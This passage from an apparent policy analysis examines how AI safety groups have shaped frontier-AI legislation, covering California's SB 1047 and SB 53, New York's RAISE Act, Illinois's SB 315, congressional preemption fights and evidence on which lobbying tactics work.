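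The score doesn't measure legal importance. Changing 7 days to 15 more than doubles a company's deadline but barely affects the score. A group's main idea could also become law in completely different words, especially after the Legislative Counsel had rewritten the text. Pham and colleagues cut bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI terms, so they could have missed borrowing elsewhere in those bills.

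Two bills can also share wording without either having copied the other. The Incident Reporting Act and the Kill Switch Act both authorise investigations "within the United States and, consistent with applicable law, outside the United States". Moran sponsored both, so one may have borrowed from the other, but legislative lawyers also routinely reuse standard enforcement clauses. Requiring ten matching sentences reduces the risk of a false match, but even then a match can't show which text came first or whether both copied a third.

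None of the three models came from an AI safety group, and the collection ends more than a year before the 2026 bills. The next test would be to run the same program on those bills, CAIP's model bill and the state laws on frontier AI. Zweifel-Keegan thought the frontier-model rules in Obernolte and Trahan's draft were very close in scope to the state versions, so wording from advocates could have reached Congress through a state legislature.

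An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act evidently had lettered definitions, as many state laws do, and somebody renumbered them without fixing the references. The act's 22 definitions are now numbered, but other passages still refer to them by letter. "Subsection (l)", for example, should point to the definition of a frontier model, which is number 12, and L is the twelfth letter. The other references to definitions follow the same pattern. The earlier version could have come from a sponsor's own staff, a state law or an outside group.

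### Who may audit an AI company?

How a bill defines an independent evaluator could decide which organisations get to inspect the largest AI companies. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department.

ethanelasky reported hearing of stricter conditions from people involved in writing legislation. An evaluator would have to be a for-profit company. It could not hire people who had recently left a frontier AI company, even if they owned no shares in it. And it could not take money from funders connected to such companies. The post doesn't say which bill the conditions were for. They came up in conversation at an event whose rules forbid naming speakers, so there is no draft to check, and the whole account rests on one person. The sections of the FRONTIER Act on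 licensing contain none of them.

ethanelasky feared that such rules could keep out METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and other established evaluators such as Apollo and Transluce, though not every condition would affect every organisation. The effect of each depends on how someone words it.

A clause reading "An applicant shall be organised for profit" would exclude every charity, regardless of its expertise or funding. Such a requirement does not obviously make evaluators more independent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the IVO, so a commercial evaluator could depend for most of its income on the few companies it inspects. A sponsor might want for-profit firms because they can raise capital and hire quickly, but a bill can admit them without excluding other applicants.

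The hiring rule has a better justification, since a new recruit may be loyal to former colleagues or hope to return. But people who recently worked at a frontier company are among those who best understand its systems. A narrower clause could bar the recruit from assessing a former employer for a year or two while still letting the organisation take the work. The House's waiting period for well-paid aides works similarly, since it restricts the former aide but not her new colleagues.

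Wording matters most for the funding rule. A ban on taking money from "any person with a financial interest in a frontier developer" might force an evaluator to refuse grants from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Many AI safety organisations depend on such grants. A drafter could instead allow the grants and bar the evaluator only from assessing Anthropic, but an investor in Anthropic might also gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Another option is to cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one funder with a financial interest in a developer, and to apply the same cap to fees from developers.

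ethanelasky thought the argument for favouring start-ups over METR was "ludicrous". That goes too far for the funding rule, which addresses a real conflict of interest, but it is a fair description of the for-profit requirement if its purpose is independence. A safety group that wanted to change these conditions would have to bring the office replacement wording, and would have to admit that some of its own allies stood to benefit.

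## What laws have AI safety groups helped to pass or block?

As of early October 2026, no federal law imposes safety duties on frontier AI developers, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a state law that does. AI safety groups formally sponsored California's law, and the other two states borrowed heavily from it. In Congress, safety groups have had more success at blocking laws than at passing them. Since 2025 they have joined much larger coalitions to stop federal lawmakers from overriding state AI laws.

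### California's first bill

Three outside groups sponsored state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Sponsors in California typically help write a bill, testify for it and recruit other supporters.

The version that went before the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) in April was strict. Before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule them out would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down, and could not have started training if an unreasonable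 risk remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check any customer buying enough to train such a model.

The bill became the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists in Sacramento that year. Ng, a critic KQED interviewed, asked whether start-ups should hire lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replied that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible.

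Wiener amended SB 1047 heavily in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Wiener removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division but kept a Board of Frontier Models. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to adapt an existing model had no duties under the bill. The state could seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

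Some of the August changes made the bill tougher. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and the state would write binding rules for auditors instead of optional guidance. Calvin, whose employer was trying to get the bill signed, presented all the August changes as a response to industry, academics and open-source developers.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that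 California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that a California-only law might be warranted.

### How SB 53 grew and shrank

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. Its three leaders came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their June 2025 report recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protections, independent evaluation and transparency about companies' safety practices.

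Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The state Senate approved the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to the California Legislature (2025). That vote is weak evidence of support for the eventual law, because in early June people were still describing SB 53 as a whistleblower bill. By July it also required developers to publish safety protocols, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents.

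An Assembly committee then proposed making the bill tougher. The California State Assembly's July analysis describes amendments that added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditing firms time to develop. The audit requirement lasted less than two months. By September, according to a later California State Assembly analysis, Wiener had removed it and made other cuts to meet opponents' concerns:

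- The main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors, including outside testers, lost their whistleblower protection.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They would send the state a confidential summary instead.

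A less conspicuous change narrowed the definition of a "critical safety incident". In July, any theft of a frontier model's weights qualified. In the final text, a theft qualifies only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model's weights. The definition of "catastrophic risk", however, became broader. It now means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, rather than 100, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage.

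The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he had vetoed SB 1047.

### What the Californian law requires

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, whether it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and every three months it normally sends the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations publish a much simpler report. All these developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees who work on catastrophic risks for reporting serious dangers.

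The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, reprinted in the Assembly's September analysis, said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. The main change is that a company can now be fined for breaking its own published promises. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A company can still rewrite its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

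### Did SB 53 succeed because it was narrower?

The Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". This is how the two compare in their final forms:

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
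| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity, ability to shut down | Nothing |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Companies renting out computing power | Must check large customers | No duties |
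| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 contains nothing that could stop a company from training or releasing a model. Its fines are also far smaller than SB 1047's. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that only just met the cost threshold could have been fined $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

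SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets the state fine a developer just for failing to publish a required document. After the August amendments, the state could fine a developer under SB 1047 only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error".

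The cuts won over some companies. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only cautious support, but it became the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Meta called the law "a positive step". With two large developers in favor, Newsom was able to present SB 53 as good for the industry when he signed it.

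But the cuts did not address the main objection in Newsom's veto message. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue threshold that excludes more companies. The trade associations pointed this out and quoted the governor's working group, which had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. Newsom signed the bill anyway. He may have changed his mind about thresholds, or they may never have mattered to him as much as his veto message suggested.

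Newsom also had a personal stake in SB 53 that he did not have in SB 1047. SB 53 carried out much of what his chosen experts had recommended, so vetoing it would have been awkward. The narrower text, the working group's report and the companies' support all arrived within a few months of each other, so we can't tell from California alone which mattered most. New York and Illinois passed similar bills in different circumstances, which provides a little more evidence.

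### New York cuts its bill after signing it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, while California was still considering SB 53. The New York bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It banned the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual outside audits and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, had urged lawmakers to withdraw it.

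Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it the following year. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the legislature removed the ban on risky releases, the audits and the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also removed a clause covering models built by "distillation", which means training a model to imitate a more capable one. A company could therefore use a frontier model to build a powerful but cheaper one that might fall outside the law.

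Much of the replacement text came from California's SB 53. Cooley found that New York had copied the bill's framework requirements, including its definition of catastrophic risk, and had copied its definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

New York still went further than California in several ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement naming certain owners, renew it at least every two years and pay a fee towards the cost of regulation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers, will run the scheme. The office can also write new rules, including extra reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature, a power that SB 53 gives no Californian agency. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

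Hochul did not get the flat $1 million penalty she had reportedly preferred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Encode supported the RAISE Act, but its part in the negotiations is much harder to trace because New York, unlike California, does not publish a list of outside sponsors. If safety groups lobbied Hochul to keep the audits and the release ban, they did not succeed.

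### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in 2026. The state House approved it unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois law draws on California's and New York's, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Developers must publish their safety practices and report significant incidents, and employees get confidential channels and whistleblower protection. Illinois also kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped, so a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level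 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but the audits don't begin until 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fines are the same as in New York.

So a bill could be broader than SB 53 and still pass, but Illinois had some advantages. Two large states had already acted, so most of the duties were no longer new to the companies. An audit requirement is also easier to pass when the companies that would have to pay for the audits aren't fighting it. Anthropic supported the Illinois measure, and by June OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state laws, including Illinois's, according to Semafor.

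The safety groups' role is least clear here. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates surrounded Pritzker at the signing ceremony. That suggests his office thought advocates deserved some credit, but it doesn't show which groups they came from or what they had done. Pritzker blamed Congress for leaving AI regulation to the states. In remarks published by the Springfield Business Journal, he said many federal politicians were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation".

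### The ten-year moratorium

While the states were writing these laws, Republican leaders in Congress were trying to override them. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known it contained the ban.

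The budget bill was going through reconciliation, so it could avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold. But the Byrd rule requires provisions in such bills to affect the budget, and a ban on state AI laws did not obviously affect it enough to qualify. In June, Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition that states would have to meet to get certain federal broadband grants. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the new spending "a fig leaf" in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, noticed that the revised bill still contained the original ban.

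The opposition was broad, and much of it was Republican. In the first week of June:

- Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines", or for taking away states' rights.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, criticised the moratorium, as did Markey and his fellow Democrat Elizabeth Warren.
- A group of 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republican, asked Congress to remove it.
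- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked it in the New York Times, and the White House was reportedly annoyed with his company for lobbying against it.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress in May to oppose the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, followed in late June. The Teamsters union and child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also opposed it. Artists had a particular interest in keeping state laws such as the one that Tennessee, Blackburn's state, passed in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

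ARI and Encode both campaigned against the moratorium. Other safety groups were poorly placed to help because CAIP was shutting down and the Alliance for Secure AI had just launched.

At the end of June, Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium, with exceptions for laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Child-safety groups and conservative activists attacked the compromise, and she abandoned it within about a day. She then proposed removing the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

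The lopsided result exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz, its chief advocate in the Senate, also voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Far fewer votes probably decided the outcome. Senate Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so if all of them voted to strike the moratorium, they needed only four Republicans. Blackburn and Hawley would have been two of those. Any group that helped win over the next two or three could claim to have made the difference, but the final tally doesn't show which senators those were.

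### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November. House Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence authorisation bill, and Trump publicly backed it. This time 36 attorneys general objected, along with Republican governors including Sanders and Ron DeSantis of Florida. ARI and other safety groups also lobbied against it. In early December the House leaders gave up on adding the ban to the defence bill and said they would look for another way to pass it.

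Negotiators dropped the ban without a recorded vote, so it is even harder to say who stopped it than it was in July. Leaders needed Democratic votes to pass the defence bill in the Senate, and many Democrats opposed preemption. A few Republican objections were probably enough to persuade them to drop the ban.

Later that month Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the California and New York laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them, as Cooley noted. In early 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override them.

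### The fight over the Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also contained a preemption clause, which would have overridden state laws on developing AI models but left states some room to regulate how people use them. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal duties for developers. Opponents said these duties did not make up for what states would lose.

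More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the clause, led by a Democratic state senator from Massachusetts and a Republican one from Ohio. They argued that the word "development" could cover laws on privacy, on discrimination against workers and home buyers, and on training models with copyrighted works or images of child abuse. They also expected technology companies to cite the clause in court to challenge state laws that Congress had not meant to affect.

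ARI has documented its own part in this campaign well. MacKenzie writes in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that ARI worked with Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others to collect thousands of petition signatures from Massachusetts voters. ARI also held a press conference where union leaders, civil rights and child-safety advocates, and legal scholars spoke. Trahan represents a Massachusetts district, so the coalition was probably trying to make the clause politically damaging for her, the Democrat whose support made the draft bipartisan.

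By then, the companies had their own reasons to want a federal law. Each additional state law gave them more reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. "The issue is that states are getting out ahead of the federal preemption," a person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to the Capitol that week to promote his company's plan for federal oversight, including mandatory reviews of new models.

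But many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they might control the House or Senate, and Republicans such as Hawley did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, answered "It's June" when Semafor asked her whether Congress could pass something in 2026.

### How much of this can the safety groups take credit for?

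AI safety groups have their strongest claim to have helped pass a law in California, with SB 53. The legislature's records list Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, described the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign" led by itself, Wiener and the other two sponsors. It has an interest in taking credit, but the sequence of events supports its account. Newsom set up his working group in response to the fight over SB 1047, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on the group's report. If the safety groups had not pushed for SB 1047, which failed, SB 53 would probably not have become law, or at least not in 2025.

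The groups also recruited allies who did not share their main worry. Encode was a driving force behind a letter in which more than 20 technology and youth organisations told Newsom that basic guardrails on social media could have made children's lives safer. SB 53's registered supporters include labour unions, parents' groups and the University of California, as well as Anthropic and several AI safety organisations. The list's 56 entries overstate the number of supporters, because Encode appears three times under different names and CAIP is still listed three months after closing.

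Still, Newsom and the companies largely decided how strong SB 53 would be. SB 1047's sponsors got a law and a set of definitions that other states could copy, but they gave up outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have forced a reluctant company to change its plans. The requirements that remain are close to what several developers were already doing voluntarily.

Other states copied those definitions, so California's sponsors can claim some indirect credit for the laws in New York and Illinois, regardless of what safety groups did there. Their influence may extend to Congress. The FRONTIER Act has the same computing threshold as New York's law, the same term for the incidents that developers must report and the same 72-hour deadline. The threshold alone is weak evidence of copying, because President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order, but the three similarities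 together make it likely that the bill's drafters consulted the state laws.

Safety groups deserve much less credit for defeating the moratorium. Semafor's reporters concluded that opposition within the Republican Party had doomed it. The Republicans who spoke out mostly talked about states' rights, children and musicians. They had heard from their own governors and attorneys general, who had their own reason to object because Congress was taking away their powers. Greene did mention killer machines, but she complained just as loudly about federalism. ARI and Encode helped to keep the opposition organised, and in 2026 ARI did visible work in Trahan's home state. But the 2025 moratorium would probably have failed without the two groups.

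## What do lawmakers and their staff say works?

Lawmakers and their aides seldom discuss lobbyists' methods on the record, so most accounts of what works in Congress come from advocates describing their own meetings. When policymakers talk to journalists about AI lobbying, they mostly talk about the companies. The clearest comparison between company lobbyists and AI safety groups comes from one anonymous congressional staffer in 2024, who thought the company lobbyists were much better.

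### "By far the best"

Henshall (2024) reported in the Time magazine article *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* that the big technology companies were outspending everyone else who lobbied on AI. He interviewed two congressional staffers, two non-profit advocates and two outside experts. One staffer said that many AI safety and civil society groups had sprung up, "but by far the best at it are the tech groups". The staffer said companies can pay for more experienced lobbyists, who understand the technical details better and know more people on Capitol Hill. The quotation comes from the full text of the article, reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali.

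The staffer was comparing company lobbying teams that had worked in Washington for a decade or more with safety groups that had been there for months. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000 on lobbying in 2023, while Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company each spent more than $10 million on all subjects.

The staffer was also rating skill, and an aide can think a lobbyist is skilled and still discount what he says. One staffer told Henshall that whenever Congress wants to make technology companies do something mandatory, "they're gonna push back on it". Aides who expect this resistance can take it into account when they listen to the companies' lobbyists.

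Both staffers said they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, although the number of organisations that reported lobbying on AI had nearly tripled in a year, to 451. Companies such as Visa and the drug maker GSK had begun to mention AI in their filings, so many of the new AI lobbyists had probably already been meeting staff about other issues.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who focuses on AI, described what lobbyists were telling him that year. "The constant theme is don't do what the EU has done," he said, according to *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The European Union had just passed its AI law, and Beyer added that he hadn't yet heard anyone defend it, so on this question he had heard only the industry's side.

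Varun Krovi, then chief lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the same reporters that he tried to build trust by offering to answer technical questions without asking for support on a bill. He called this "incredibly powerful". Craig Albright, top lobbyist for a software trade group, said much the same about his own work and described Congress as "an open door". No lawmaker or aide in the story confirmed Krovi's claim. If both lobbyists were right, education helped the companies at least as much as it helped the safety groups.

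### Did that judgement change by 2026?

Lawmakers had become much harsher about the AI companies. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said billionaires could not be trusted to keep people safe, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money.

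These four criticised chief executives and political donors, whereas the staffer in 2024 praised lobbyists. A company can have an unpopular chief executive and excellent lobbyists, so the remarks don't show that the staffer's verdict was wrong or out of date.

Two other complaints were about lobbying itself. In October 2026 Anthropic had to explain an AI safety bill it had drafted that would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. One of its senior policy officials then walked back parts of the bill, and Curi reports that officials trusted the company less as a result. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strong federal rules replace them. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, said that OpenAI's policy proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. Both companies had well-funded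 lobbying teams but evidently still looked inconsistent or evasive.

It is harder to tell whether lawmakers now think better of the safety groups. The most favourable remark came from Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), he named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as measures that both large developers and safety advocates already supported, and said this part of the debate could move quickly. Liccardo seems to value the advocates' support, but he was praising their agreement with the developers, and the developers' support may have been what mattered.

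Other remarks were less flattering. In 2023 Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that the field did not often select for "diversity of America", according to POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, who would not be named, said that people who bring extreme predictions about AI usually damage their own credibility. Quartz had reported earlier that lawmakers were receptive to people who acknowledged both AI's promise and its risks.

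No lawmaker or aide in these reports repeated the 2024 comparison of the two sides' lobbyists. The companies' reputation had clearly fallen by late 2026, but that could help a safety group only if lawmakers' offices trusted it more than they trusted the companies.

### Who in Congress understands AI?

Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, announced in October 2026 that he was hiring a fellow to work only on AI. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is* (Irwin, 2026) quotes him as saying that every other office has a designated person for AI issues, "but it's one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". The fellow will join his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027, alongside the aide who already handles legislation. Moran is looking for someone with experience in AI, policy research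 or national security.

Irwin could find no other House member who had directly recruited an aide to work on nothing but AI.

Moran needs the help more than some of his colleagues. Personal offices usually rely on briefings from committee staff for technical knowledge. Moran sits on the taxation and ethics committees, which have little to do with AI, and on a select committee on China, which has technology specialists but can't mark up bills.

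The majority party hires most committee staff, so Democrats will replace many of the staff experts if they win the House in November 2026. A safety group that has spent two years explaining AI to a committee's Republican staff may have to start again with their successors.

Some lawmakers would rather not build up expertise in AI. The unnamed committee leader who spoke to Solender supported a proposed select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me", and thought it "would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth. That is reasonable for an office with many other subjects to cover, but a detailed technical briefing would probably be of little use to it.

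Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that aides often come to him with little instruction beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI". He thought the shortage of technical people was worst on the right. His think tank trains congressional staff in AI policy, so he has an interest in describing the need as large, but Moran's account of other offices supports him.

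Congress used to employ its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in the 1990s, when Newt Gingrich was pushing for smaller government. In 23 years the office wrote about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, under a politically balanced board of twelve legislators. It cost $22 million a year at the end, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

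The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take over some of this work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the team "better than nothing". He said Congress could pay for as much expertise as it liked, but voters often think it has too many staff already.

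Meanwhile, technology companies do much of the teaching of congressional staff. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides travelled to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The group included aides to the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The hosts were lobbying for a federal law to override state AI rules. Any safety group would find it hard to get several days with the aides working on the federal AI bill, though the trip doesn't show that any of them changed their minds.

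Offices may also have good reasons to listen to the companies. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, argued in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that the industry has distinct knowledge of new capabilities and of how well safety tests work. Rules written without that knowledge might fail or do harm. Kosar wanted someone who could help legislators "understand what they're not being told". A safety group can point out what company briefings leave out, but it has its own views, and an aide with no technical background will struggle to tell what the group has omitted.

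These accounts suggest that offices want a place to start, an explanation they can follow, usable text and some idea of who will object. Most of these accounts come from people who supply those things. Moran's decision to hire a fellow is better evidence because it commits his office to something. He apparently wants an expert who answers to him, and the fellow will be able to check a lobbyist's claims as well as understand them.

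### Why a staffer's praise may not measure influence

Staffers are polite to nearly everyone, as Akash noted after his meetings in 2023, and they tend to praise whatever saves them work. Suppose a safety group gives an aide an excellent briefing, while a trade association gives her a dull one but persuades the committee's chair not to schedule a markup. The aide would recommend the safety group, even though the trade association had stopped the bill.

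Members of Congress have the opposite bias, because few want to admit that a lobbyist changed their mind. Lobbyists told Irwin that Moran was quietly nudging other Republicans towards a stronger position on AI safety. Moran rejected the description and said that lawmakers decide their policies for themselves. He may be right, but he had reason to say this even if the lobbyists were right, because his colleagues would not like him taking the credit.

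The 2024 remark is more believable than a quote in a press release because an anonymous aide has less reason to flatter or to protect a boss, but it is still one person's impression. A better test is to compare what an office does after a group contacts it with what similar offices do when the group has not contacted them.

### Which tactics have the best evidence?

By that test, contact from constituents works best. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would get phone calls from constituents about a particular bill, then compared how the two groups voted. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points.

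Because the legislators who got calls were chosen at random, the difference is unlikely to reflect which of them already liked the bill. But the study covered only one bill in one state. Members of Congress hear from far more people than state legislators do, and frontier AI bills attract organised opposition, so a safety group's calls in Washington would probably have an effect smaller than 12 points.

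There is also evidence that congressional offices don't know what their constituents think. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed about 100 senior aides, asking them to estimate support for several national policies among their own member's constituents, and compared the answers with estimates from a large opinion survey. The aides were often badly wrong. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed impressions.

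The survey didn't cover AI, and it can't show that the business groups caused the errors, since aides may seek out groups that share their outlook. But when an aide tells a safety group that voters back home don't care about AI, the group has reason to check. A national poll, such as the one Representative Ted Lieu cited for his Kill Switch Act, wouldn't settle this, because the aide is talking about one district. Calls from thirty constituents about a named bill would be more relevant, as long as the callers used their own words and knew what they were asking for.

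There is good evidence beyond aides' accounts that supplying draft text works. An earlier comparison of bill wording showed that one federal bill on AI and civil rights followed an advocacy group's model almost sentence by sentence. Offices also reuse each other's text. Moran told Irwin that he was looking at a proposal from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, that combined parts of his incident-reporting and kill-switch bills.

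How an office divides a bill's text also matters. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft ran to 269 pages, and as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it by committee, and by September the Science Committee had approved the bills it received, according to Saxena. None had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in Energy and Commerce. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said.

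Draft legislative text ranks below constituent contact because the evidence for it mostly concerns what offices introduce rather than how members vote. A draft also helps only if a member is willing to sponsor it, and CAIP apparently found no sponsor.

The evidence on meetings is about who gets them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who lived in the district and had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

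Kalla and Broockman's experiment fits what lobbyists have long assumed, and it should worry charities, which can't donate to candidates. A volunteer who arrives as an ordinary constituent will usually meet a junior aide. But the experiment measured who came to the meeting, not whether the office acted afterward, and a chief of staff can listen to a donor for half an hour and then do nothing. The economists' work on former staffers doesn't measure whether offices acted either.

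ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 200 lawmakers in just over a year. If those lawmakers then did more about AI than similar lawmakers it had not briefed, that would be evidence of influence.

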